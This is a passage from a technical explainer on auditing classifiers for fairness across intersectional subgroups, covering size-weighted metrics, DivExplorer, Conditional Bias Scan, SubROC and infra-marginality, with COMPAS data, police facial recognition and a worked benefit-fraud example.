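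As with the two age groups in B, one subgroup had most of the excess false positives and another had most of the excess misses. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the program made no false positives, but among subjects in the reference set it missed 13.1% of Black subjects and 8.7% of white subjects. Most of that gap came from Black men, whom it missed 17.0% of the time, compared with 9.9% for Black women, though the difference between Black men and Black women narrowly failed to reach significance.

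The threshold also affects how concentrated the disparity is. At 0.7, the false positive rate was 71.6% for Black women, 26.8% for Black men and 11.6% for white subjects. Black men contribute about 7 points of the 39-point gap at this threshold, so a finding that they are barely affected holds only at the stricter threshold.

A false match may harm the person whose custody picture is returned, rather than the unknown person in the submitted photograph, though both usually belong to the same demographic group. How many people in each group are at risk depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by reweighting its searches to match arrest figures. Black women were about 1% of the people arrested but, at a threshold of 0.7, would make up 9% of the false top candidates. White men were 69% of the people arrested and would make up 29%. The problem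 is thus by far the most severe for Black women, although white men would appear more often among the false candidates.

The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had lobbied to keep the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The label "ethnic minorities" is too broad to guide a repair because it groups Black women with Black men, and in the laboratory's figures the false positive rate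 at 0.8 was 25 times as high for Black women as for Black men.

### Weighting by size

Fairness gerrymandering suggests that an auditor should test many subgroups, but some of them will be tiny. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by building size into the test. Their measure for false positives multiplies two numbers:

- the share of the whole population that is both in the subgroup and truly negative
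- the absolute gap between the subgroup's FPR and the overall FPR

The test multiplies the share of all claims that are honest and come from a subgroup by the gap between that subgroup's FPR and the overall rate. A classifier passes if this product stays within the tolerance for every subgroup in a chosen collection. The paper also gives an algorithm for searching large collections. In the example, 40 of the 2,500 claims are honest claims from B-younger, a share of 0.016, and the subgroup's FPR is 0.294 above the overall rate, so the product is about 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.01 the classifier passes, even though its FPR for younger claimants in B is four times A's.

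Multiplying the product by 2,500 converts it to a number of people. The classifier flagged about 12 more honest younger claimants than it would have at the overall rate. Because the measure is a subgroup's contribution over the whole test set, a tolerance of 0.01 allows 25 excess false positives in any subgroup. The classifier could therefore flag 29 of the 40 honest younger claimants and still pass.

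Kearns and colleagues justify the weighting statistically. No imperfect classifier can treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because one such subgroup consists of exactly the people it misclassifies. Rates in small subgroups are also unstable. One more false positive would raise B-younger's FPR by 2.5 points, but it would raise the FPR of a subgroup with one true negative from 0 to 100%. It would change the weighted score by at most 1/2,500, whatever the subgroup's size. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted scores in a sample will be close to the true ones for all subgroups at once, as long as the collection of subgroups is not too complex.

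Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting gaps by group size lowers the standard for minorities. They propose a principle of "minimal justice", under which groups that already face discrimination should not get a weaker standard of fairness than others. Size weighting violates this principle whenever those groups are small, because a group a tenth the size of another may have a gap ten times as large. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has essentially no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass. The weight also depends on the group's share of the data, where disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented.

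They add that the measure discourages auditors from collecting data. In the fraud example, suppose the auditor tested three times as many younger claimants in B and found the same error rates. B-younger's score would rise from 0.005 to 0.013, and the classifier would fail even though its behavior hadn't changed, so a developer who wanted to pass would do better to leave younger claimants out of the test.

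The objection seems right about what a tolerance should mean. A small sample is a reason to doubt that B-younger's true FPR is 40%, but it doesn't make 40% acceptable if the figure is correct. Himmelreich and colleagues would keep one standard for every group and use hypothesis tests to handle the uncertainty. Size-weighted scores are still useful for finding where most of the excess errors are, as long as the auditor also reports the unweighted gaps.

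### An inequality index with two parts

Economists have long divided income inequality into a part between groups and a part within them. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, do the same for classifiers with a family of measures called generalized entropy indices. They first assign each person a benefit, b, from the classifier's decision. With n people and an average benefit of μ, the version they use in their experiments is:

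index = (1/2n) × sum over all people of [(b/μ)² − 1]

The index is zero when everyone receives the same benefit, and it is the exact sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The analyst finds the between-group part by replacing each person's benefit with their group's average and recalculating the index. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the groups' indices, where each weight is the group's share of people times the square of (group average/μ).

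The benefit depends on the kind of fairness at issue. For equal FPRs, only honest claimants count, and each gets 0 if the classifier flags them and 1 if it doesn't. In the fraud example, the index is then 0.059. The part between A and B is 0.0001, or 0.2% of the total. Treating B's two age groups separately raises the between-group part to 0.0011, or 1.9%. This part also equals half the sum of each group's share times (group average/μ − 1)², and B-younger's term makes up 98% of it.

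The between-group part is small even though B-younger's FPR is four times everyone else's. Most of the index arises because, within every group, the classifier flags some honest people and not others. Speicher and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained classifiers on the COMPAS data and varied the threshold. For one classifier, a logistic regression, overall unfairness reached about 0.6, while the part between groups defined by sex and race never exceeded 0.01. Such a small between-group part doesn't show that disparities between those groups hardly mattered.

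They also prove that crossing the groups with another attribute never reduces the between-group part. If every person were a separate group, that part would be the entire index. Two audits are therefore comparable on this measure only if they use the same groups.

For the COMPAS figures, Speicher and colleagues used a benefit that covers both kinds of error. A correct decision scores 1, an undeserved advantage 2 and an undeserved disadvantage 0. In the fraud example, a missed fraudster would get 2 and a wrongly flagged honest claimant 0. The average benefit is then 0.984 in B and 0.960 in A, so B appears better off even though it has higher rates of both errors. Missed frauds offset false positives in the average, although a wrongly flagged claimant gains nothing when a fraudster goes undetected. B's 40 missed frauds offset most of its 48 false positives, while A's 80 offset only half of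 its 160.

The index is better suited to checking a repair for side effects. When Speicher and colleagues trained COMPAS classifiers to equalize FNRs between white and non-white defendants, inequality among white defendants rose, and at some settings the overall index rose too. Comparing the two groups' FNRs would have shown the narrower gap but not these increases.

### Shapley values for groups

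The Shapley value, the same average over orders that gave the split by error type, can also divide a rate among groups. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, treat each group as a player. The value of a set of groups is the classifier's rate for all their members together, divided by a random classifier's rate. They set the random classifier's rate at 0.5 if the two outcomes are equally likely and at the overall base rate otherwise. The empty set has a value of zero.

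In the fraud example, before dividing by the baseline, B adds its full FPR of 13.33 points if it joins first. If it joins after A, it adds 0.61 points, the difference between the overall rate and A's. The average is 6.97 points. The same calculation gives 3.64 points for A. The two values add up to the overall FPR of 10.61%, and their difference of 3.33 points is the FPR gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues prove that, for any two groups, the values are equal only if the rates are equal, and the difference between the values is the ordinary gap divided by the baseline.

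With two groups, then, the method finds nothing that subtraction wouldn't, and its percentages are easy to misread. For example, B receives 66% of the total but has only 23% of the false positives. In the paper's test on census records, the classifier predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. For the true positive rate, men receive 1.047 and women 0.565, which Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe as 65% and 35% of the classifier's improvement, although men were 85% of the actual high earners. The useful figure is the difference of 0.482, which at a baseline of 0.5 means a gap of 24 percentage points in the true positive rate.

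A second stage of the method divides each group's value among the classifier's inputs. Age contributes 0.430 to the difference between men and women, weekly hours 0.281, education 0.067 and marital status −0.296. Inputs can therefore offset each other, as subgroups can, so two groups with equal rates may still have large differences that cancel out. This stage requires measuring performance with some inputs removed, which is impossible with only predictions, labels and group membership.

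The link to ordinary gaps no longer holds when the method is extended directly to three groups. If A, B-older and B-younger are the players, their values for the FPR are −2.5, −1.2 and 14.2 points before dividing by the baseline. These still add up to the overall rate, but A and B-older receive different values despite having the same FPR, because pooling B-younger with a large group dilutes its high rate more than pooling it with a small one. By contrast, the subgroup sum, with A as the reference, gives B-older a contribution of zero. For several attributes, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues propose working in stages rather than extending the method directly.

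## Searching for affected subgroups that nobody named in advance

An auditor can split group B by age only after thinking of age, and a handmade list soon leaves out most of the possible subgroups. Himmelreich and colleagues counted the 2,592 subgroups that fix a value for all six attributes. If a subgroup may leave some attributes open, as "young women of any nationality" does, each attribute has one more option and the count rises to 14,040 (3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 13). If a subgroup may also combine several values of one attribute, such as any of three nationalities, the count rises to about 395 million, while the test set has only 2,500 claims.

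People also tend to list the categories that the law already recognizes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

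A search algorithm goes through the combinations instead. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applied such algorithms to medical imaging and found significantly larger performance gaps in the discovered subgroups than in demographic ones. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the algorithms look for subgroups with large gaps, while the demographic groups were not chosen by the size of their gaps.

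### How DivExplorer works

DivExplorer is an open-source tool that checks every combination of attribute values with enough people in it. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, describe how it works:

1. Cut every numeric attribute into ranges. In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offenses becomes 0, 1 to 3, or more than 3. The classifier itself can still use exact numbers.
2. Mark each case for the error under study. For the FPR, a truly negative case gets 1 if the classifier flagged it and 0 if not, and truly positive cases drop out.
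3. List every combination of values whose share of all cases, called its support, reaches a chosen minimum. Adding a condition never makes a subgroup larger, so when a combination falls below the minimum, the tool can skip everything more specific.
4. Compute the error rate in each combination and subtract the rate in the whole data set. The result is the subgroup's divergence.
5. Rank the combinations by divergence.

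In the fraud example, the FPR for the whole test set is 10.6%. The divergence is 2.7 points for group B and 29.4 points for B-younger. B-younger therefore ranks first, as long as the minimum support is no higher than 2.4%, its share of the claims.

An earlier tool, Slice Finder, stops refining a subgroup once the subgroup looks bad enough. This saves time but can miss worse subgroups within that subgroup. If 2.7 points were bad enough, such a search would stop at B and never reach B's younger claimants. Pastor and colleagues prove that DivExplorer finds every combination above the minimum support. It usually takes only seconds, and in a later paper they report about a dozen seconds for 100,000 combinations.

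### The COMPAS results

The COMPAS data that they searched cover 6,172 defendants and six attributes. They counted only high-risk scores as flags, a stricter cut-off than ProPublica's main one, so the overall FPR is just 0.09 and the overall FNR is 0.70. They first ran the search with a minimum support of 10%, or about 617 people. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, lowered the minimum to 1.75%, or about 108 people. The worst subgroups were:

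| Minimum support | Error | Worst subgroup | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | FPR | Black men aged 25–45 with more than three prior offenses | 0.31 |
| 1.75% | FPR | Men under 25 with more than three prior offenses | 0.68 |
| 10% | FNR | Defendants aged 25–45 with no prior offenses and under a week in jail | 0.93 |
| 1.75% | FNR | White defendants over 45 on misdemeanor charges | 1.00 |

Lowering the minimum changes which attributes define the worst subgroup, as well as the size of the gaps. Race helps define the worst subgroup for false positives at a minimum of 10% but not at 1.75%, although the defendants and their scores are the same.

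In both of the smaller subgroups, one error rate is above average and the other is below. Young men with long records have an FNR of 0.36, about half the overall rate, and the older white defendants have an FPR of 0.01. Scores are probably high generally in the first subgroup and low generally in the second, which may partly reflect different base rates.

The FPR of 0.68 also comes from very few people. The minimum support counts everyone in a subgroup, but an FPR uses only those who did not reoffend. Pastor and colleagues print a t-statistic, the size of the gap relative to its uncertainty, beside each gap. The t-statistic and the rate together imply 22 non-reoffenders, of whom the score flagged 15. The FNR of 1.00 comes from about 70 reoffenders, all of whom the score missed.

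Because the search covers every combination above the minimum, it also shows where adding an attribute shrinks a gap. Black men had an FPR of 0.15, compared with 0.09 overall, but the FPR for Black men with no prior offenses was 0.10. Pastor and colleagues call an attribute value "corrective" if it brings a subgroup back toward the average. In the fraud example, being older is corrective in B because it moves the false-positive divergence from +2.7 points to −0.6.

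### Crediting the attribute values

The subgroup "men under 25 with more than three prior offenses" combines three conditions. To show which matters most, DivExplorer uses Shapley values to divide the subgroup's divergence among them. The calculation needs the rate of every subgroup defined by only some of the conditions. Each of those is at least as large as the original subgroup, so the search has already computed its rate.

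For the young men, age and prior offenses account for similar shares of the 59-point divergence, and being male adds little. For the older white defendants, being over 45 contributes most. In the subgroup from the first search, having more than three prior offenses contributes most, followed by being Black, and sex again contributes little.

A second measure, global divergence, averages a value's effect over all the combinations it can join. Pastor and colleagues show why it helps using 50,000 artificial cases with ten yes-or-no attributes, where they planted errors only in cases whose first three attributes match. As in fairness gerrymandering, the problem is hard to see one attribute at a time. Measured individually, those three attributes show less divergence than some irrelevant ones, whose divergence is due to chance, but global divergence identifies all three. In the COMPAS data, being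 Black has almost as much global divergence as having more than three prior offenses.

### Training a second model as the auditor

Listing every combination of attributes is impractical when there are dozens of them, and impossible when attributes are left numeric. Kearns and colleagues instead treat the search for the subgroup with the largest size-weighted gap as a prediction problem.

In the fraud example, the auditor gives each honest claimant a score of 0.894 (1 minus the overall FPR) if the classifier flagged them and −0.106 if it did not. The scores in any subgroup add up to its excess false positives. For B-younger, the sum is 16 × 0.894 − 24 × 0.106, or about 12, the same excess as before. The auditor then trains a model to predict these scores from the protected attributes alone, and the people with positive predictions form the suspected subgroup. To look for subgroups with unusually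 few false positives, the auditor reverses the signs of the scores and trains the model again.

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is about as hard as agnostic learning, the task of finding the best rule of a given form when no rule fits the data perfectly. This is because a subgroup with a large weighted gap gives a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected attributes, and a good enough rule of that kind can be used to find such a subgroup. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always find the best rule in a reasonable time when there are many attributes, even for simple rules such as "has this attribute and that one".

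Hsu and colleagues later studied subgroups that lie on one side of a straight boundary through the attributes. If a common cryptographic assumption holds, no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful audit of all such subgroups, or reliably report whether an unfair one exists, even when the attributes follow a bell curve. But they give an algorithm with a guarantee for boundaries through the center of the data. With bell-curve attributes, each of those boundaries splits the population in half, so the guarantee doesn't cover small minorities.

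In practice, Kearns and colleagues use linear regression as the auditor, although it has no guarantee. In their main test, a classifier predicts which of 1,994 US communities have high rates of violent crime, and the 18 protected attributes mostly describe racial makeup. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) starts from a classifier with an error rate of 0.12 and a worst weighted gap of 0.026, which is equivalent to a 26-point FPR gap for a tenth of the population. Retraining the classifier against each subgroup the auditor found brought the gap below 0.005 and raised the error rate to 0.16.

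They also trained classifiers to equalize false positive rates on each protected attribute separately, then ran the auditor on these classifiers. On three of four data sets, they did much worse on subgroups than the classifiers trained against the auditor.

The gap that the regression finds is only a lower bound, because the regression may miss a worse subgroup. To check for this, Kearns and colleagues tested 400 subgroups by brute force on the crime data. In the original classifier, 61% of these subgroups had weighted gaps above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds of retraining, none had a gap above 0.0028. This is reassuring, but the brute-force check was feasible only because they cut the protected attributes from 18 to two.

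Another approach uses an optimization solver to search for the worst subgroup. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that, for demographic parity, this is the subgroup whose share differs most between flagged and unflagged people, and that nearly the same holds for the FPR when only true negatives are counted. B-younger makes up 7.7% of the honest claimants whom the classifier flagged and 1.4% of those it didn't, a bigger difference than for B as a whole. But Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers are fast partly because they give up strict correctness, so failing to find an unfair subgroup doesn't prove that there is none.

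### Conditional Bias Scan

DivExplorer and the regression auditor both compare a subgroup with the whole population. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) notes that most methods for finding high-error subgroups also do this, so they don't contrast one group with another. Conditional Bias Scan does. The user names a protected class, such as Black defendants, and the scan searches within it for the subgroup that the classifier treats most differently from similar people outside that class.

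Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, begin with a choice of error. For false positives, the scan keeps only truly negative cases. It then estimates *p*, the chance that the classifier would flag each member of the class if it treated them like similar people outside. The estimate comes from a model trained on outsiders, with extra weight on those whose other attributes resemble the class's. Each subgroup gets the score

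score = largest value, over *q*, of the sum of [flag × ln *q* − ln(1 − *p* + *qp*)]

where *flag* is 1 for a flagged person and 0 otherwise, and *q* is a common factor by which the subgroup's odds of a flag exceed expectation. A high score means that the flags are much easier to explain with raised odds than without.

If B is the protected class in the fraud example, *p* is A's rate of 10%, since A has no recorded ages. B-younger scores 12.4 and B as a whole scores 2.0, so the scan returns B-younger. For missed frauds, B-older scores 3.4 and all of B scores 2.9. To keep descriptions short, Boxer and colleagues subtract a penalty from a subgroup's score for each attribute value in its description. With the penalty of 1 that they used for COMPAS, B-older would fall to 2.4 and the scan would report all of B, even though B's younger claimants have the same FNR as A.

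The scan starts from a random subgroup and improves it one attribute at a time until no change raises the score, then repeats from other starting points. Because the highest score among many subgroups can be high by chance, the scan compares it with the highest scores from reshuffled data without bias.

Boxer and colleagues tested the scan on 100 data sets that combined real COMPAS attributes with invented outcomes and scores. They biased the scores of one random subgroup in each data set and measured how much the search result overlapped with that subgroup. All four versions of the scan beat GerryFair (the public version of the regression auditor) and Multiaccuracy Boost. The other two methods did nearly as well when the bias covered the entire protected class. The test favored the scan somewhat, because the planted bias had the form that the scan assumes.

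On the real COMPAS scores, with defendants scoring 5 or above flagged, the scan for false positives among Black defendants picked out Black men. Their false positive rate was 0.44, compared with 0.19 for other men, a gap of 25 points. The known gap between all Black defendants and everyone else was 22 points (0.42 compared with 0.20). When the protected class was defendants under 25, the scan picked out those arrested on felony charges.

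The result depends on how well the model estimates *p*, and a scan for false positives will also flag a subgroup that merely has a higher base rate. The auditor must still name the protected class, so the scan will miss problems unrelated to membership in that class.

### Searching on ranking quality

The COMPAS searches above used two different thresholds. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a threshold by using the scores themselves. It measures how well the scores rank people within each subgroup, mainly with ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. ROC AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

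The simplest search looks for the subgroup whose AUC is furthest below the AUC of the whole data set, but it works badly. On 199,523 census records, with a minimum subgroup size of 20, the five subgroups it ranked worst had an average of 25 members, and only one passed a significance test. About 4% of their members had a negative label, or roughly one person per subgroup. If the classifier gives that person the highest score in the subgroup, the AUC is zero.

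SubROC therefore multiplies the shortfall by the subgroup's size and by a factor that favors a balance of positive and negative cases. It also subtracts the best score of any broader subgroup, so that an extra condition helps only if it raises the score, and it tests the results on data kept out of the search. With these changes, the top five subgroups in the census data averaged 6,753 members, and 99 of the top 100 passed the test. Their average shortfall was 0.05, down from 0.95 in the simple search. On a credit-approval data set of only 690 records, none of the 41 candidates passed.

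Siegl and colleagues also planted a fault in another set of census records by reversing the scores of 54 people, which lowered the AUC for that subgroup from 0.90 to 0.10. The simple search missed the subgroup, while SubROC ranked it first. But SubROC missed it when they replaced ROC AUC with either of two other measures of ranking quality, so its success depends heavily on the measure.

The AUC can also miss unfairness because it depends only on how the classifier ranks people. If a classifier added ten points to everyone's score in one subgroup, more of the subgroup's honest members would cross a common threshold, but the ranking within it would stay the same. SubROC can find subgroups where the classifier separates positives from negatives poorly, but it will overlook those where the classifier separates them well and scores everyone too high.

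| Search | Input | Looks for | Returns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivExplorer | Flags, true labels, attributes cut into ranges | Largest gap from the whole data set | Every combination above the minimum support | Omits small subgroups and gives long, repetitive lists |
| Regression auditor | Flags, true labels, protected attributes | Largest size-weighted gap | One subgroup, defined by a weighted sum of attributes | May miss the worst subgroup; hard to describe in words |
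| Conditional Bias Scan | Flags or scores, true labels, attributes cut into ranges, a protected class | Most anomalous difference from similar people outside the class | One subgroup with a significance level | Relies on a model of expected treatment |
| SubROC | Scores, true labels, attributes | Largest shortfall in ranking quality | A short list, tested on separate data | Doesn't register scores that are uniformly too high or too low |

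### Findings that repeat one another

A ranked list of ten subgroups may contain only one or two distinct findings because subgroups can overlap. In the second COMPAS search, "men under 25 with more than three prior offenses" ranks first for false positives and "under 25 with more than three prior offenses" ranks second. By the same backward calculation, the second subgroup's false positive rate is 16 of 26 non-reoffenders, so the two subgroups differ by four people. The top three subgroups for missed reoffenders all consist of people over 45 on misdemeanor charges and have an FNR of 1.00, so they are evidence of a single pattern.

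DivExplorer can prune the list by dropping any subgroup whose divergence barely changes when one of its conditions is removed. The example on PyPI, the public index of Python software, uses a threshold of one percentage point. At that setting, the worst subgroup from the first COMPAS search is dropped, because its divergence is 21.1 points without "male" and 22.0 with it. The top subgroup is then Black defendants aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offenses, of either sex. The two subgroups of young defendants would both stay, since their divergences differ by almost seven points, even though that difference comes from four people. SubROC's penalty doesn't reliably remove overlap either. In one set of census records, the average overlap between its top five subgroups was 61%, compared with 48% in the simple search.

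### Cut-points and minimum sizes

Most of these searches need numeric attributes split into ranges, and someone has to choose the cutoffs. If a slightly higher age limit moved 40 honest claimants, four of them wrongly flagged, from B-older to B-younger, the FPR for B-younger would fall from 40% to 25% (20 of 80), even though the classifier's decisions were the same.

Finer ranges also tend to produce larger gaps. Pastor and colleagues prove that splitting a range never hides a gap, because a subgroup's rate is the weighted average of its parts' rates, so some part must be at least as far from the overall rate as the whole subgroup is. When they split "more than three prior offenses" into four to seven and more than seven, the second part had a larger FPR gap than the original range. An auditor can therefore make the worst subgroup look worse just by using finer ranges, until further splits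 would fall below the minimum subgroup size.

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from psychological testing that can use variables such as age or income without dividing them into ranges. In simulations, FairTree and an established search tool called SliceLine both had satisfactory false alarm rates, and one version of FairTree was better at detecting real differences.

A search that sets a minimum subgroup size misses smaller groups. With a minimum support of 10%, a search of the fraud test set would need 250 claims per subgroup. It would return A, B and B-older but leave out B-younger, which has 60 claims and by far the highest FPR. Collecting more data would not help, since the minimum is a share of the total. The search would still miss a minority that makes up 5% of the population, even in a data set of ten million.

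Pastor and colleagues justify the minimum on the grounds that rates in small subgroups fluctuate and that a gap matters more when it affects more people. Himmelreich and colleagues' objection to size weighting also applies to the second reason. The first reason is sound, but it supports a minimum effective sample size, such as 30 true negatives for the FPR, rather than a minimum share of all cases. B-younger would meet that minimum with 40, but the young men in the COMPAS data would miss it with 22.

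### Credit is not cause

Shapley credit for an attribute value describes how error rates vary among the people in the data. It does not show what caused the errors, or even whether the classifier uses that attribute. When two values always occur together, each gets half the credit it would receive alone. Race and prior offenses overlap less completely in the COMPAS data, but if police arrest Black Americans more often for the same crimes, some of the credit for a long record also belongs to race.

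The credit can also change while the subgroup stays the same. In the fraud data, only B has recorded ages, so "younger" and "younger and in B" describe the same 60 claims. Of B-younger's 29.4-point divergence, being younger is credited with 28.0 points and being in B with 1.4. Suppose the auditor then obtained ages for A and found 160 honest younger claimants there with an FPR of 10%. The credit would become 16.0 points for being younger and 13.4 for being in B. Group membership would then seem nearly as important as age, even though none of the classifier's decisions had changed.

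## Why a gap appears, and when it says little about the classifier

The auditor now knows that group B's extra false positives fall on younger claimants and its extra missed frauds on older ones, but not why. The classifier may be worse at judging these claimants' cases, the claimants may differ from group A in ways that would give almost any classifier unequal error rates, or their records may be wrong. Retraining might help if the classifier judges their cases badly, but it can't correct the records, and it may do harm if the classifier already applies the same standard to everyone.

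### One threshold, unequal error rates

Suppose a fraud score is perfectly calibrated, so that 20% of claimants who score 0.2 are fraudulent and 60% of those who score 0.6 are, whatever their group. The benefits office flags everyone who scores above 0.5. Two new groups, C and D, have 1,000 claimants each. In C, 80% score 0.2 and 20% score 0.6. In D, half score 0.2 and half score 0.6.

| | C | D |
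|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 720 | 600 |
| of whom flagged | 80 | 200 |
| *FPR* | *11%* | *33%* |
| Fraudulent claimants | 280 | 400 |
| of whom not flagged | 160 | 100 |
| *FNR* | *57%* | *25%* |

The office treats people with the same risk identically, and 60% of its flags are correct in each group. The FPR is three times as high in D only because a larger share of D's honest claimants have the higher score. If the office screened another 1,500 low-risk claimants from D, it would flag none of them, but D's error rates would then equal C's.

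Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. An office applies one standard if it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, the same way in every group, but error rates also count people far from the threshold. The problem also affects "outcome tests", which compare how often decisions about each group turn out well, such as how often borrowers repay. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a test that estimates the thresholds and the risk distributions together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simpler outcome test can mislead in practice.

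Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that gaps in error rates reflect the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. In the COMPAS data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. If the best detention threshold for society were a 25% risk, the best way to equalize false positive rates would be to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The paper prints these two thresholds the other way round, but its argument requires this order.) Courts would then detain some white defendants below the 25% threshold and release some Black defendants above it, often putting other Black people at risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore think that equalizing error rates can hurt both groups.

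They also reject the idea that a higher FPR means the score is less informative about a group. Their own risk model ranked Black defendants slightly better than white ones, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75, even though Black defendants had a much higher FPR. When they blurred the scores of Black defendants, the FPR fell, but it matched the white rate only once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

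But using a single threshold on a calibrated score doesn't prove that a decision-maker is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants. It ignores evidence that many of them are creditworthy and scores everyone by zip code alone, yet its scores may still be calibrated. In D, a score of 0.4 for every claimant would also be calibrated, and with a threshold of 0.35 the office would flag all 600 honest people. The infra-marginality defense therefore also requires the score to use the relevant information available.

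Deborah Hellman, a law professor, gives the best-known reply in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that precision helps a decision-maker know what to believe about a flagged person, but deciding what to do requires weighing the harm that mistakes cause. She concedes that a difference in error rates doesn't by itself show that a score weighs those harms differently for each group. It still shows how the base rates affect people, and she thinks this gives the decision-maker a duty to check the data more carefully, especially about groups that have suffered discrimination, and to hesitate before using even accurate data if doing so would add to a past injustice. For example, if Black pupils left school early because their schools were bad, using a score that counts their education against them would make past mistreatment a reason for more.

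Because of infra-marginality, an FPR gap doesn't show that the threshold is biased. But an honest claimant in D can still object that she is three times as likely to be investigated as an honest claimant in C, and that she can't change the risks of other people in D. The office could reduce her burden. If it found information that moved half of the claimants scored 0.6 to 0.9 and the other half to 0.3, the FPRs would fall to 1% and 4%, although it would miss more frauds in both groups unless it also lowered the threshold. It could also make a flag less painful by continuing to pay claimants while it investigates.

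### Adjusting for case mix

The kinds of cases a group contains are its case mix. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine how differences in case mix affect even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data. They distinguish four simple ways in which groups can differ:

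| Difference | What it would mean for benefit claims | What accounts for a performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group has more claims with missing payslips, which carry the same risk in both | The claims' features |
| Outcome shift | Missing payslips carry a higher risk in one group | The scores, if the model is the best possible for each group |
| Label shift | One group has more fraud, but fraudulent claims look alike in both, and so do honest ones | The true labels, if the model ignores group membership |
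| Presentation shift | Fraud is equally common, but fraudulent or honest claims look different in each group | The scores, on the same condition as for outcome shift |

Even the best possible model doesn't guarantee equal performance on every measure in any of these cases. C and D are an example of covariate shift. Under label shift, a model that ignores group membership has the same FPR and the same FNR in both groups, however much their base rates differ. An auditor therefore can't dismiss an FPR gap just by pointing to unequal base rates, because the gap also depends on how the base rates came to differ.

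To test an explanation, Pfohl and colleagues compare a subgroup with a reweighted version of the whole test population. The auditor chooses a control variable, such as the features, the true label or the score. Each person in the population then gets a weight proportional to the probability that somebody with their value of the control belongs to the subgroup. This gives the population the subgroup's mix, and the remaining difference is

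adjusted gap = subgroup's rate − population's rate after reweighting

C and D together have an FPR of 280/1,320, or 21%, so D's unadjusted gap is 12 points. D accounts for 500 of the 1,300 people with a risk of 0.2 and 500 of the 700 with a risk of 0.6. Weighting the people at each risk level by D's share gives the equivalent of 600 honest claimants, 200 of whom are false positives. The weighted FPR is 33%, the same as D's, so the adjusted gap is zero.

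A bad classifier can have an adjusted gap of zero. If it flagged all the low-risk claimants and none of the high-risk ones, the FPR would be 67% both in D and in the reweighted population, so the adjusted gap would be zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for features can't separate poor fit from case mix. Controlling for the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group, but badly unfair models can pass that test too. The method also has little to compare when the features nearly reveal who belongs to which group, because few people outside the subgroup then resemble those in it.

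Their simulations used 50,000 cases to train each model and 20,000 to test it, and controlling for features removed the gaps only under covariate shift or when the groups barely overlapped, as the theory predicts. They also used Californian census records to predict two outcomes, and compared performance across racial and ethnic groups. Features accounted for more of the performance differences when the model predicted who earned more than $50,000 than when it predicted which people on low incomes had public health insurance. In the insurance task, differences in the groups' recorded features generally didn't explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group.

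The way people enter a data set can also create a gap. If selection depends only on features that the model uses, the best model for the sample also works for everyone else. One of the simulations instead selected people by outcome, keeping 80% of negative cases in both groups but 50% of positive cases in the first group and 25% in the second. People whose true risk is 60% then appear in the sample to have a 48% risk in the first group and a 32% risk in the second. A model could learn these figures perfectly and pass a calibration test on the sample, yet underestimate everyone's risk outside it, and by more in the second group.

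### How large a gap the base rates can excuse

Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, worry about excusing too much. If everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and everyone in another has a 49% chance, a threshold of 50% gives FPRs of 100% and 0%. The score is perfectly calibrated, and an earlier method that adjusts fully for risk would accept the result. Menghani and colleagues think that a two-point difference in risk can't justify such a disparity, though a difference between 99% and 1% might. Their rule for the FPR is

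subgroup FPR − FPR of everyone else ≤ λ × (subgroup risk − risk of everyone else)

where both risks are averages over truly negative people, and λ is a number that the auditor chooses. If the subgroup's average risk isn't higher, its FPR may not be higher either. Setting λ to zero demands equal FPRs, while a very large λ lets almost any difference in risk excuse any gap.

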